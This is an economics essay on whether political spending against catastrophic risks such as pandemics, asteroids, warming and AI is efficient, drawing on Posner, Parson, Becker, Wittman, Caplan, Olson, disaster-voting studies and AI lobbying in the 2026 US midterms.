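Richard Posner applied inverse cost-benefit analysis to spending against bioterrorism. The method starts with the spending and the loss and works out the probability that would justify the spending. He put the loss at $1 quadrillion, made up of $700 trillion for the deaths, at $7 million each, and $300 trillion for other harm.

Posner applied the same division to other risks. The table lists his inputs beside separate probability estimates, as Parson gives them in his review of Posner's book. The bioterrorism estimate is Parson's own guess.

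| Event | Yearly spending | Assumed loss | Implied yearly probability | Separate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism, 100 million deaths | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year |
| 2 km asteroid, 1.5 billion deaths | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 a year |
| 10 km asteroid, human extinction | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 50 million a year |
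| Abrupt global warming | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 1,000 to several per cent over a century |

The two asteroid rows use the same $4 million in spending, which looks about right when judged by the larger asteroid but thousands of times too low when judged by the smaller one. This is partly because Posner valued a life at $2 million for the smaller impact and only $50,000 for the larger. He thought that people care much less about risks below one in a million. The lower value also explains why human extinction appears in the table as a smaller loss than the deaths of 1.5 billion people. Parson found none of Posner's arguments for the discount persuasive. Without the discount, the loss from the larger asteroid would be $60 quadrillion and the implied probability about 1 in 15 billion.

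Posner gave the implied probability of catastrophic warming as 1 in 388,000, both in his book and, according to Reason, in his talk. Parson found that an arithmetic error had made this figure ten times too small. He also noted that Posner had left out about $3 billion a year of spending on climate technology. After correcting for both and allowing for the decades before such warming might occur, Parson got about 1 in 10,000, which is within the range of expert opinion. On these figures, spending on that risk might have been about right.

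### How much risk does the money remove?

Posner's division ignores the marginal benefit of spending, so even with perfect inputs it gives the true probability only under a special assumption. Parson works out what that assumption is with a little algebra. Let E be yearly spending, L the loss if the disaster happens and P its yearly probability, and suppose that spending reduces the probability according to

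P = k ÷ E^a

where k is a constant and a measures how strongly the risk responds to money. Society wants the smallest possible total of spending and expected loss, E + P × L. One more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by a × P × L ÷ E. At the best budget that reduction equals exactly one dollar, and rearranging gives

E ÷ L = a × P.

Posner's ratio of spending to loss therefore equals the probability only if a is 1, meaning each doubling of the budget halves the risk. If a is 0.1, a doubling cuts the risk by about 7 per cent, and the same $2 billion is the right budget for a probability of 1 in 50,000.

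The formula also shows what someone has to believe to defend the $2 billion budget. With Posner's loss figure and the low end of Parson's guess, a probability of 1 in 10,000, the budget is right if a is 0.02, which means that doubling the budget would cut the risk by only 1.4 per cent. Anyone who accepts those two numbers and thinks another $2 billion a year could cut the risk by more than that has to conclude that the government was spending too little. Whether it could is a much more useful question than whether 1 in 500,000 sounds too low, because people who know about vaccines and disease surveillance can try to answer it.

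In extreme cases the division gives no guidance. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right budget is zero, however likely the disaster. If a cheap measure would eliminate it, the right budget is tiny, even if the expected loss was huge. Posner also considered the risk that a particle collider could set off a reaction that destroys the Earth, and said that nobody was spending anything to prevent it. Taken literally, this implies that society thinks the disaster is impossible. Parson replied that the physicists' safety studies should count as spending, but his main point was that money is hardly relevant, because the way to avoid the risk is not to run the experiment. The best protection against bioterrorism may likewise include stronger police powers and limits on research, whose main drawback is that they restrict people's freedom.

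Parson was fairly forgiving of these problems. Posner meant the method only for rough comparisons between numbers that are far apart, and a thousandfold gap can still be meaningful when the estimates are quite imprecise. Even then, the method doesn't show how much more a government should spend, or on what.

### One equation, three unknowns

Posner concluded from his figures that the biodefence budget was too low. A defender of the efficiency argument starts from the same figures but assumes the budget is about right, and infers that either the probability must be low or further spending must do little good. The arithmetic doesn't show which of them is correct.

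Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well and more data of the same kind would not help. If a government has set its budget for a risk at the best level, then

probability × loss × fraction of the risk removed by the next dollar = 1 dollar.

An outsider sees the budget but not the three quantities on the left of the equation, which are the government's beliefs and values. The equation fixes only their product, so a high figure for one can always offset a low figure for another.

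Two hypothetical countries each spend $100 million a year on preventing an engineered pandemic, which both think would cost them $10 trillion. People in the first country are frightened. They put the chance of a pandemic at 1 in 100 a year, but they believe that the useful measures are already in place and that another $1 million would remove only one part in 100,000 of the risk. People in the second country are calm. They put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, but they think another $1 million would remove 1 per cent of the risk.

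| | Frightened country | Calm country |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed by the next $1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected loss avoided by the next $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

In both countries, the next $1 million would prevent exactly $1 million of expected loss, so each has the best budget given its own beliefs and values. An outsider who saw only the $100 million could not tell which country expects a disaster within a few generations and which hardly thinks about one. A third country might fear a disaster as much as the first does, but value its citizens' lives a tenth as much, believe spending is ten times as effective, and also spend $100 million.

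The equation also holds only if we assume that the government has chosen well. Without that assumption, the product on the left could be $1, $50 or two cents, whatever the budget is. Using the budget as proof of good judgment is therefore circular. For any amount of spending, however foolish, someone can find a probability, a loss and a rate of progress that would make it ideal. If a country spends nothing on a danger, for example, someone can always say it must think the danger is unlikely, hopeless or not very important.

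An outsider can learn more from changes in a budget than from its level. Suppose scientists convinced everyone that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic was really 1 in 100,000. The frightened country would have reason to cut its spending sharply, while the calm one would keep spending as before. McFadden's method works on the same principle, since it relies on decisions in which costs and benefits differ. However, the events that change catastrophe budgets tend to change several things at once. Covid spending, for example, may show what people will pay to fight a pandemic already under way, but Covid also changed their views about how likely pandemics are and how well vaccines work.

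The other solution is to estimate two of the unknowns independently and work out what the third would have to be. Parson's formula was used this way above, where a loss and a probability led to a claim about how little another $2 billion would achieve. This method judges the budget using studies of the danger and of the programmes that might reduce it, instead of treating the budget as evidence.

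### Does a society have preferences at all?

So far the argument has treated a country as if it were one person with one set of wishes. Suppose instead that three legislators have to decide what to do with $1 billion. They can buy vaccines, secure nuclear material or cut taxes, and they rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | Vaccines | Nuclear security | Tax cut |
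| Legislator B | Nuclear security | Tax cut | Vaccines |
| Legislator C | Tax cut | Vaccines | Nuclear security |

Two of the three legislators prefer vaccines to nuclear security, two prefer nuclear security to a tax cut, and two prefer a tax cut to vaccines, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the legislators vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides where the money goes, and an outsider can't infer the legislature's preference from the result.

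The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking for the group. It requires the rule to work whatever rankings people hold, to place one option above another whenever everyone does, and to rank any two options based only on how individuals rank those two. Any rule that meets these conditions makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

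Social preferences can still be meaningful. If everyone agrees that vaccines are the best use of the money, that is also the group's preference. When voters are deciding only how much to spend on a single programme, and each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it, majority voting consistently selects the amount favoured by the voter in the middle. Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that use nothing but people's rankings of the options. Cost-benefit analysis avoids it by measuring how much people would pay, but this gives more weight to people with more money.

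Comparing spending on pandemics, nuclear war and AI is the harder case because it involves dividing money among several purposes at once, and voters' preferred divisions can't always be ranked from less to more. Majorities can then prefer one division to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. When that happens, a majority would have chosen another division of the same money over the one that passed, and that alternative may have lost only because of the order in which the options were voted on.

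## Whether political competition makes spending efficient

Several economists have argued that competition for votes and influence pushes governments towards efficient policies, even if no single vote shows what a society wants. Their work is the best support for the efficiency argument's premise that the political process reflects citizens' preferences roughly in proportion to how strongly they hold them.

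### Stigler's test of time

George Stigler, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, made the boldest claim when he wrote that "all durable social institutions, including common and statute laws, must be efficient". Boudreaux (1996), in *Was Your High-School Civics Teacher Right After All?*, recalls hearing him defend it in a 1990 lecture. Stigler reasoned that governments regularly replace expensive ways of reaching a goal with cheaper ones, so a policy that has lasted for decades has beaten many alternatives. He thought analysts who call such a policy wasteful usually judge it by their own goals, when they should use the goals society has adopted through its government.

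Stigler chose a hard case, the American sugar subsidies, which Boudreaux says made consumers pay two to three times the world price. Stigler agreed that consumers would gain if the subsidies could disappear at no cost. But sugar farmers are a powerful lobby, and someone would have to defeat them or buy them off. Stigler argued that if this were worth the expense, somebody would already have done it.

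Even if Stigler was right, his claim covers only policies that have lasted. It could apply to nuclear arsenals, which governments have funded for eighty years, but not yet to most AI safety spending, which began only in the last few years. Total spending on AI safety has grown several times over since 2020.

### Becker's pressure groups

Stigler's colleague Gary Becker published a model in 1983 that explains how politics might reduce waste. In the model, one group wants a subsidy and another would pay the taxes for it. Both spend time and money on political pressure, such as donations, lobbying and advertising. Each group adds pressure until another dollar spent on it would bring back only a dollar in higher subsidies or lower taxes. The result depends on each group's size and how well it stops its members from free-riding, or leaving the work to others.

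Moving money between the groups also destroys some of it. People work less when taxes rise, and farmers plant subsidised crops on unsuitable land. Because of this loss, which economists call a deadweight cost, taxpayers lose more than a dollar for each dollar the government raises, and the subsidised group gains less than a dollar for each dollar the government pays out. A more wasteful policy therefore gives its supporters less to gain from pushing for it and its opponents more to gain from resisting it. *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities* (2008), a working paper on farm policy, quotes Becker's result: "An increase in deadweight cost reduces the equilibrium subsidy."

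A simplified version shows the effect in numbers. Suppose two groups are fighting over whether a policy passes, and its chance of passing equals the supporters' share of all the money spent on lobbying. The supporters would gain G and spend x, while the opponents would lose L and spend y. Another dollar of lobbying is worth exactly a dollar to the supporters when

G × y ÷ (x + y)² = 1

and to the opponents when

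L × x ÷ (x + y)² = 1.

Together these give x ÷ y = G ÷ L, so the policy's chance of passing is G ÷ (G + L). The table applies this to three invented policies, with money in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Supporters' gain | Opponents' loss | Supporters spend | Opponents spend | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant to farmers, with no waste | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Price support for farmers, with waste | 60 | 120 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 33% |
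| Flood wall | 300 | 100 | 56.3 | 18.8 | 75% |

The wasteful price support does worse than the cash grant, and the flood wall, which creates far more value than it costs, does best. If politics worked like this, a government would tend to build the flood walls that are worth building.

The table assumes both sides are equally good at turning money into pressure. Suppose instead that the price support costs 100 million taxpayers $1.20 each. Hardly any of them will write to a legislator over $1.20, so suppose a dollar of their lobbying has only a twentieth of the effect of a dollar from the farmers. The price support then passes 91 per cent of the time and the cash grant 95 per cent. Waste still lowers a policy's chances, as Becker found, but only slightly. If the flood wall's supporters are the disorganised side and its opponents are well organised, its chance of passing falls from 75 to 13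 per cent.

Becker's result compares policies with the same supporters and opponents. It gives a reason to expect that a lobby will get its money in one of the less wasteful ways. It doesn't give a reason to expect that the best policies will win regardless of who supports them. Similarly, Boudreaux accepts that governments have little reason to carry out their chosen tasks wastefully, but denies that those tasks must be worth doing. For example, a government could run its nuclear arsenal as cheaply as possible even if the money would do more good in vaccine research.

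Lobbies don't always get their money in the least wasteful way either. Stigler, in *Theory of Regulation*, asked why the powerful American oil industry got import limits instead of cash. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the American Political Science Review, offers an explanation for a similar puzzle in farming. Farmers' political power depends on their numbers. Price subsidies keep people in farming and attract newcomers, so farmers may prefer them to a less wasteful payment that would let the group shrink. In Drazen and Limão's model, from *Government Gains from Self-Restraint* (2004), a government improves its bargaining position with lobbies by limiting the cash it can give them, and then pays them partly through less efficient subsidies. In both cases the wasteful policy can last because it is useful to someone with power, so its survival doesn't show that it is efficient.

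### Wittman's defence of democracy

The economist Donald Wittman made a broader case in a 1989 article and a later book, *The Myth of Democratic Failure*. He thought economists were inconsistent when they trusted markets but not elections, since the same people take part in both. Bryan Caplan, a persistent critic of Wittman, outlines the case in *Week 8* of his lecture notes. According to Wittman, anyone who says that democracy fails is assuming that voters are extremely stupid, that politicians face little competition, or that political bargaining is too expensive. He doubted all three assumptions.

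Voters can make sensible choices without knowing much. Party labels work like brand names, and a voter who cares about guns can follow the advice of a gun-rights or gun-control group. Candidates also pay to publicise each other's failures. Ignorant voters will make mistakes, but Wittman expected their mistakes to go in both directions and cancel out.

He compared elections to company takeovers. A challenger can win office by promising to change an unpopular policy, and incumbents who know this will change it first. Retiring politicians might be tempted to break promises, but their party has a reputation to protect and can reward good behaviour with support or another job.

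Bargaining is supposed to remove whatever waste remains. A few hundred legislators can make deals that hundreds of millions of citizens could not. Take the price support in the table, which is worth $60 million to farmers and costs everyone else $120 million. If farmers gave it up for $80 million in cash, they would be $20 million better off and everyone else would be $40 million better off, provided the government could raise the cash without waste. A politician who arranged the deal could expect thanks from both sides.

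The same reasoning applies to catastrophes. If citizens would gladly pay another $10 billion a year for protection against pandemics, a candidate should be able to win votes by offering it. Someone who thinks the budget is too small therefore ought to explain why no candidate has taken the opportunity. That request is fair, and it is the part of Wittman's argument most useful to a defender of existing budgets.

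### Voters who pay nothing for their mistakes

Boudreaux's explanation begins with a difference between voting and shopping. People who buy a bad car have to drive it, but a single voter almost never decides who governs. Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $1,000 to you, and your vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Voting for that candidate is then worth a hundredth of a cent to you. You lose almost nothing by voting for whatever sounds noble or satisfying, even if you would be much more careful with $1,000 of your own. Boudreaux takes this point from the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky, and compares such voters to a factory that pollutes a river because people downstream bear the harm.

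Even careful voters convey very little information when they vote. Boudreaux counts at most nine votes that an American can cast in national elections over six years, while the government deals with tens of thousands of issues. He likens this to a supermarket where customers must choose between a few carts that someone else has filled. A citizen might be willing to pay twice as much to prevent a pandemic as to prevent a nuclear war, but will probably choose a candidate because of taxes or abortion. The winner can't learn of the two-to-one preference from that vote, but political competition makes spending efficient only if government responds to such differences.

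Wittman's point that mistakes cancel out depends on the mistakes being random. Suppose 10 per cent of voters understand a question and all choose the better policy, while the other 90 per cent toss a coin. The better policy wins with 55 per cent of the vote. Economists call this the miracle of aggregation, because a mostly ignorant electorate has chosen as if it were well informed. If the ignorant voters instead lean 60 to 40 towards the worse policy, the better one gets only 46 per cent and loses.

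Caplan argues in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) that voters "gravitate to the same mistakes", so their errors compound. In one survey he cites, Americans guessed, on average, that foreign aid took up 10 per cent of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1 per cent.

Wittman (2005) gave three answers in *Reply to Caplan*. First, the average guess about foreign aid is partly a statistical artefact, because nobody can guess less than zero but people can guess far too high. The median guess would probably be closer to the truth. Second, he suspected that people who overestimate foreign aid would still oppose it if they knew the real figure, in which case they lose little by being wrong. Third, consumers also have strange beliefs and spend heavily on worthless remedies, yet most economists don't conclude that markets fail.

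The second answer works better for yes-or-no questions than for budgets. Someone who believes that aid takes 10 per cent of the budget and wants to halve it is asking for 5 per cent, which is five times what the government spends. If they learned the true figure, they might still dislike foreign aid, but "cutting" it to 5 per cent would make no sense. Mistaken beliefs about the pandemic budget's size could distort demands for spending in the same way.

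The comparison with consumers is stronger, because critics should not hold voters to a standard that nobody meets. But people who buy a useless remedy mostly waste their own money and can stop buying it whenever they like. A voter's mistake costs the whole country money, and correcting it requires many other people to change their minds. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Irrationality and the Microfoundations of Political Failure*, argues that voters hold false beliefs because being wrong does them no personal harm, and that this is enough to make many of the standard accounts of political failure plausible again.

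### How long competition takes

Part of the disagreement is about what political competition eventually achieves and how soon. In *The Democratic Efficiency Debate and Definitions of Political Equilibrium*, Sutter (2002) points out that Becker and Wittman look at equilibrium, the state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. He suggests that their critics are mostly describing the process that leads there.

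Economists on Wittman's side argue that voters' ignorance can't sustain a subsidy in equilibrium, since sooner or later a rival politician or a research institute will tell voters about it. If the subsidy then lacks support, it will end. If it has enough support to survive, its beneficiaries no longer need to hide it and can ask for the money in a less wasteful form. Whether an economist finds waste in equilibrium therefore depends largely on which opportunities they assume somebody will eventually notice and take.

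Sutter thinks politics may reach efficient outcomes much more slowly than markets. Elections are rare, each vote covers many issues, and politicians can gain from delay. One of his examples is the plan to stimulate the American economy after the recession of 1990–91. It was an issue in the 1992 presidential election, and Congress was still debating it in 1993, two years after the recession had ended.

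Delay in correcting spending matters more when the harm can't be undone. Suppose a country spends far too little on preventing a plague that has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year, and political competition will correct the mistake in thirty years. The country's spending would be efficient in equilibrium, but there is a 26 per cent chance that the plague strikes before then.

### Can a policy fail the test?

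Another problem with Stigler's defence of sugar subsidies is that, by the same reasoning, every existing policy is efficient. He counted the farmers' political power as one of the costs of abolishing the subsidies, but the only evidence that abolition would cost more than it was worth was that nobody had abolished them. Something always keeps an existing policy in place, and an economist can call that thing a constraint. If Congress abolished the subsidies next year, Stigler could say that they were efficient until the lobby weakened, and that abolition was efficient afterwards.

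Efficiency in this sense nearly means that people did what they thought best in the circumstances. Stigler (1984), in *Economics the Imperial Science*, observed that people seek an efficient way to reach almost any goal, even a little quiet from noisy children. Calling a budget efficient is informative about the world only if efficiency also requires people's beliefs about the consequences to be roughly right, and Caplan's evidence challenges the assumption that they are.

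Wittman can fairly answer that some constraints are real. Oranges cost more in Alaska than in Florida because someone has to transport them, and nobody calls that wasteful. Negotiating with lobbies and informing millions of voters also takes real effort. Boudreaux replies that people created many of the political obstacles and could remove them. Information is naturally hard to get, but a lobby may deliberately make it harder for consumers to find out what a subsidy costs them. Boudreaux also notes that Wittman is inconsistent, because he blames the inefficiency of dictatorships partly on high bargaining costs but doesn't treat such costs as a source of inefficiency in democracies.

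Voters' beliefs are one constraint on spending that people can change. A critic who argues publicly that a country spends too little on pandemics is trying to change them. Even if the budget is the best possible given what voters now believe, that doesn't answer the critic, who is claiming that those beliefs are wrong.

Wittman's better answer to the charge that nothing could prove him wrong is to make predictions. He expects voters to support a policy less when its cost rises, just as shoppers buy less of a product when its price rises. He also proposed experiments in which people earn money for solving a difficult problem, either alone or by majority vote. He predicted that majorities would choose better than individuals and larger groups would do better still. If majorities did worse, he wrote, "then I am wrong and Caplan is right".

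These predictions could fail, so Wittman's theory is testable, but they are much weaker than his conclusion. Voters who think a pandemic is a hundred times less likely than it is may still want fewer vaccines when vaccines become more expensive. They would pass the test even though their budget would be far too small. Wittman himself says it is extremely difficult to judge whether people are irrational by looking at levels rather than changes, and the efficiency argument is about levels. Caplan replied in *Rejoinder to Wittman* that Wittman had almost abandoned the strong assumption about voters' beliefs on which his best-known results depend, and that the weaker standard is compatible with "vast democratic inefficiency".

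Boudreaux still presumes that a long-lived policy is efficient unless evidence shows otherwise, which is the weak version of the efficiency argument. This presumption should be stronger where political competition is closer to what Becker and Wittman describe.

### Conditions for efficient prevention

In Becker's model, political competition would favour worthwhile protection against catastrophes if the people protected could organise about as well as the people paying. A trade association or campaign group can lobby for the people protected, as long as its interests are close to theirs. A vaccine company, for example, will push for more vaccine purchases but has no similar reason to push for a treaty that would make vaccines less necessary.

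Wittman's argument requires voters, or the experts and groups they follow, to be right on average about the danger. They needn't know the exact probability of a pandemic, but if most of them underestimate it, politicians competing for their votes will offer too little protection. Fiercer competition will only make politicians follow the mistake more closely.

Voters also have to see results soon enough to reward or punish the people responsible. Snow clearing is close to the ideal case, because residents know by the next morning whether the ploughs came, can compare their streets with those of the next town, and know which mayor to blame. Efforts to prevent rare disasters are much harder to judge, because good and bad policies can produce the same results for decades.

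## Why preventing rare disasters wins little political support

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups, such as the people a pandemic might kill, often fail to organise. A lobbying victory benefits everyone in a group, including members who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. One member of a small group with large stakes may still gain enough to pay for the whole campaign, but hardly anyone has a reason to start one in a large group whose members each have little to gain.

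### Who has a reason to lobby

Suppose a pandemic programme would be worth $40 to each of 300 million people, or $12 billion, and a $30 million campaign would raise its chance of passing by ten percentage points. The campaign would add $1.2 billion of expected public benefit, far more than it costs. But a citizen who gives it $100 raises the programme's chances by one in three million, which is worth about a thousandth of a cent to that citizen. A manufacturer that would earn $500 million from the programme gains $50 million on average from the campaign, so it would pay the full $30 million itself.

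Protection can therefore attract lobbyists if somebody sells it. Olson's logic implies that governments will buy products more readily than they will impose restraint. Weapons contractors and the towns around their factories have a large stake in American spending on nuclear weapons, but no company profits from a treaty that prevents weapons from being built. Vaccine makers will lobby for stockpiles, while nobody earns much from stricter rules for virus laboratories. AI developers have the most direct reason to resist caution, because a rule that delays a new model immediately costs its developer revenue, while everyone shares the benefit of greater safety.

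Olson accepted that large groups can organize if they offer their members a private benefit. A motoring club can lobby for better roads because drivers join it for breakdown cover. It is hard to think of a similar service that would bring millions of people into an association against nuclear war.

### When one country pays and others benefit

Like citizens, governments are tempted to let others pay for a global public good, such as a lower chance of a worldwide plague. Such a good benefits people in many countries whether or not they paid for it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for anyone else.

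The table gives invented figures for a country that receives a quarter of the world's benefit from preventing a plague.

| Spending on prevention | Expected loss avoided worldwide | Expected loss avoided in the country that pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Second $1 billion | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Third $1 billion | $6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Fourth $1 billion | $3 billion | $0.75 billion |
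| Fifth $1 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Sixth $1 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |

Suppose the country's economists know every figure in the table and its parliament follows their advice exactly. The country will spend $3 billion, because the fourth billion would save its own people only $750 million. Spending another $2 billion would still be worthwhile for the world as a whole, because it would avoid $5 billion of losses.

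Adding more countries doesn't solve the problem. If the rest of the benefit goes to three similar countries, none of them will pay for the fourth billion, and the four will only argue over who pays for the first three billion. A country with 2 per cent of the benefit would not pay even for the first billion. All four large countries would gain from a treaty to split the cost of the extra $2 billion, but each would gain even more if the others signed and it stayed out.

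The size of the shortfall depends on how strongly the risk responds to money. In Parson's formula, the yearly probability of a disaster is k ÷ E^a, where E is spending. A country that receives a share s of the benefit will minimise E + s × probability × loss, and its best budget is

s^(1 ÷ (1 + a)) × the best budget for the world.

If a is 1, a country with a share of one quarter spends half the amount that would be best for the world. If a is 0.1, it spends 28 per cent of that amount.

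Even if every country's budget reflected what its citizens want for themselves, the world's spending would still be inefficient, because moving money into prevention would do more good. The inefficiency would be smaller if citizens also cared about foreigners and their governments acted on that concern.

### People who cannot vote yet

Much of the benefit of prevention goes to people who are not yet born. Suppose $10 billion would buy protection that lasts a century and avoids $300 million of expected losses a year. The total avoided is $30 billion, ignoring interest, which would reduce the value of the later benefits. Voters who count only the next thirty years see a benefit of $9 billion, which is less than the cost, and turn it down. If three quarters of the benefit goes abroad and they leave that out too, they see only $2.25 billion.

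Future people can't take part in the bargains that Wittman relied on, because they have no votes or donations to offer. They have some influence because many voters care about their grandchildren, and a government can borrow so that future people pay part of the cost. But nobody can ask them how much protection they would want to pay for.

### How voters treat relief and preparedness

Floods and storms happen often enough for researchers to check whether voters reward prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines election results, disaster damage and federal spending for American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. It then tests whether the president's party did better in a county when the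 county received more money than usual, allowing for national swings, the county's disaster damage and its previous vote.

Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, and they estimate that every $27,000 of relief won one extra vote. Voters responded to payments that went directly to individuals, but not to collective help such as grants for clearing debris.

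Voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so difficulty telling which president deserved the credit doesn't seem to explain their indifference. They also didn't reward larger projects, which should have been easier to notice. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

One study compared preparedness spending over two election cycles with disaster damage in the next. By this estimate, a 1 per cent increase in spending, about $6.7 million, reduced later damage by 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million, a return of $7.37 for each dollar. Benefits in later years, after allowing for interest and wear, bring the total to about $15. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

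The estimate is imprecise, as the study's margin of error implies that a dollar of preparedness spending avoided between $1.60 and $13 of damage in the first cycle. It is also an average, so if officials chose the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge they probably did, the next project would do less good. Still, more preparedness would be worthwhile even if the return fell far below $15, and that figure counts only damage to property and crops.

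Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found a similar pattern in French towns whose incumbents sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans reduced the harm disasters did to town budgets, but voters did not reward the incumbents for the plans.

### Do voters want prevention after all?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief. Of the 2,932 Americans they surveyed in 2021, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would put relief first. Even among Trump voters and people who distrusted government, a clear majority chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

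The researchers also asked people how likely they were to re-elect an imaginary governor who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, or declined to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

People can be generous in a survey because it costs them nothing, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at 11 disaster prevention proposals that state legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all proposals that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. If one more of the 11 had failed, the rate would have been 73 per cent. The comparison is good evidence that voters don't single out prevention for rejection, but not that they especially like it.

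What voters know about spending helps reconcile the two American studies. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, and a ballot paper names the project, but in an ordinary election few voters know what the president spent on flood control in their county. Officials may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

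Neither interpretation helps the efficiency argument. If voters are indifferent to preparedness, they are passing up something that would save them money. If they want it but never learn who provided it, even a strong preference has almost no effect on spending, so the premise about politics fails.

### Prevention that governments did pay for

Governments have sometimes paid for protection whose benefits were spread across the world. The World Health Organization's intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967 and ended natural transmission ten years later, at a cost of roughly $300 million. The United States had been spending about half that every year on vaccinating its own people and keeping the disease out, so it could have paid for the whole campaign and recovered the money in about two years. Olson's theory allows for this, since a group can get what it wants if one member gains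 more than the full cost.

Asteroid surveys were also cheap enough for one country to pay for alone. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which initially cost a few million dollars a year. Astronomers were a small group with a strong interest in the work, and they could show Congress their progress by counting the asteroids they had found, even though none was about to hit Earth.

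Nuclear arms control had powerful opponents, including people whose jobs depended on weapons. But two governments owned nearly all the warheads, so each stood to gain a great deal from an agreement and couldn't leave the other to solve the problem. Satellites helped each check what the other was doing. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, many of them for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and five years later the superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. How much the protests contributed is debatable, but they are hard to explain with Olson's theory, because each marcher gave up a day for a benefit that was just as likely without that one person.

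Preventing an engineered pandemic has few of these advantages. Many countries have laboratories that could make a dangerous virus, and progress can't be measured by counting discoveries. AI is closer to arms control in that a few companies build the most capable models, but checking what they do is harder than photographing missile silos.

Voters may also respond to prevention if officials make it visible. In the late 1990s the US government gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Healy and Malhotra report that the president's party gained 1.9 per cent more in counties that received grants than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. They call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

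### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested Olson's theory on AI. The industry organised early, as he would have expected. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a large technology investment firm, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

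Leading the Future got little for its spending, losing all three competitive general-election races it entered, according to *The AI factions* (Gage 2026). Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and receives money from the AI developer Anthropic, did better. The Democrats it backed in November won, though most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two other groups, which campaign against the industry's political power, opposed ten candidates between them in November, and all ten lost.

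Most of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that year, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing to the Democrats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Overall win rates are also a poor guide to a campaign group's influence, because groups can back candidates who are certain to win. One cryptocurrency network advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

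A June Democratic primary in New York is more informative because both candidates belonged to the same party. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, so the better-funded side lost there as well. But Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money did not elect an opponent of regulation.

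These results don't show that a large, scattered public defeated a small, rich lobby. By Gage's count, the safety and anti-industry groups spent $44.4 million on campaigning, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Anthropic, which has a large commercial stake in how Congress regulates AI, gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White says the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Gage counts Anthropic's money on the safety side, but the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic among the AI companies and donors that gave more than $180 million to influence the elections.

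Both classifications fit Olson's theory in that a few donors with a great deal at stake paid for much of the campaigning. The theory has more trouble explaining why a company would pay to bring stricter rules on itself. Anthropic's leaders may believe the danger is serious, expect the rules to burden rivals more, or both. The public gains an ally with money, but that ally may not want the same rules as the public does.

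Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but this is weak evidence of support for preventing AI disasters. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life. People who live beside a proposed data centre are a fairly small group with a lot to lose, the kind of group Olson expected to organise.

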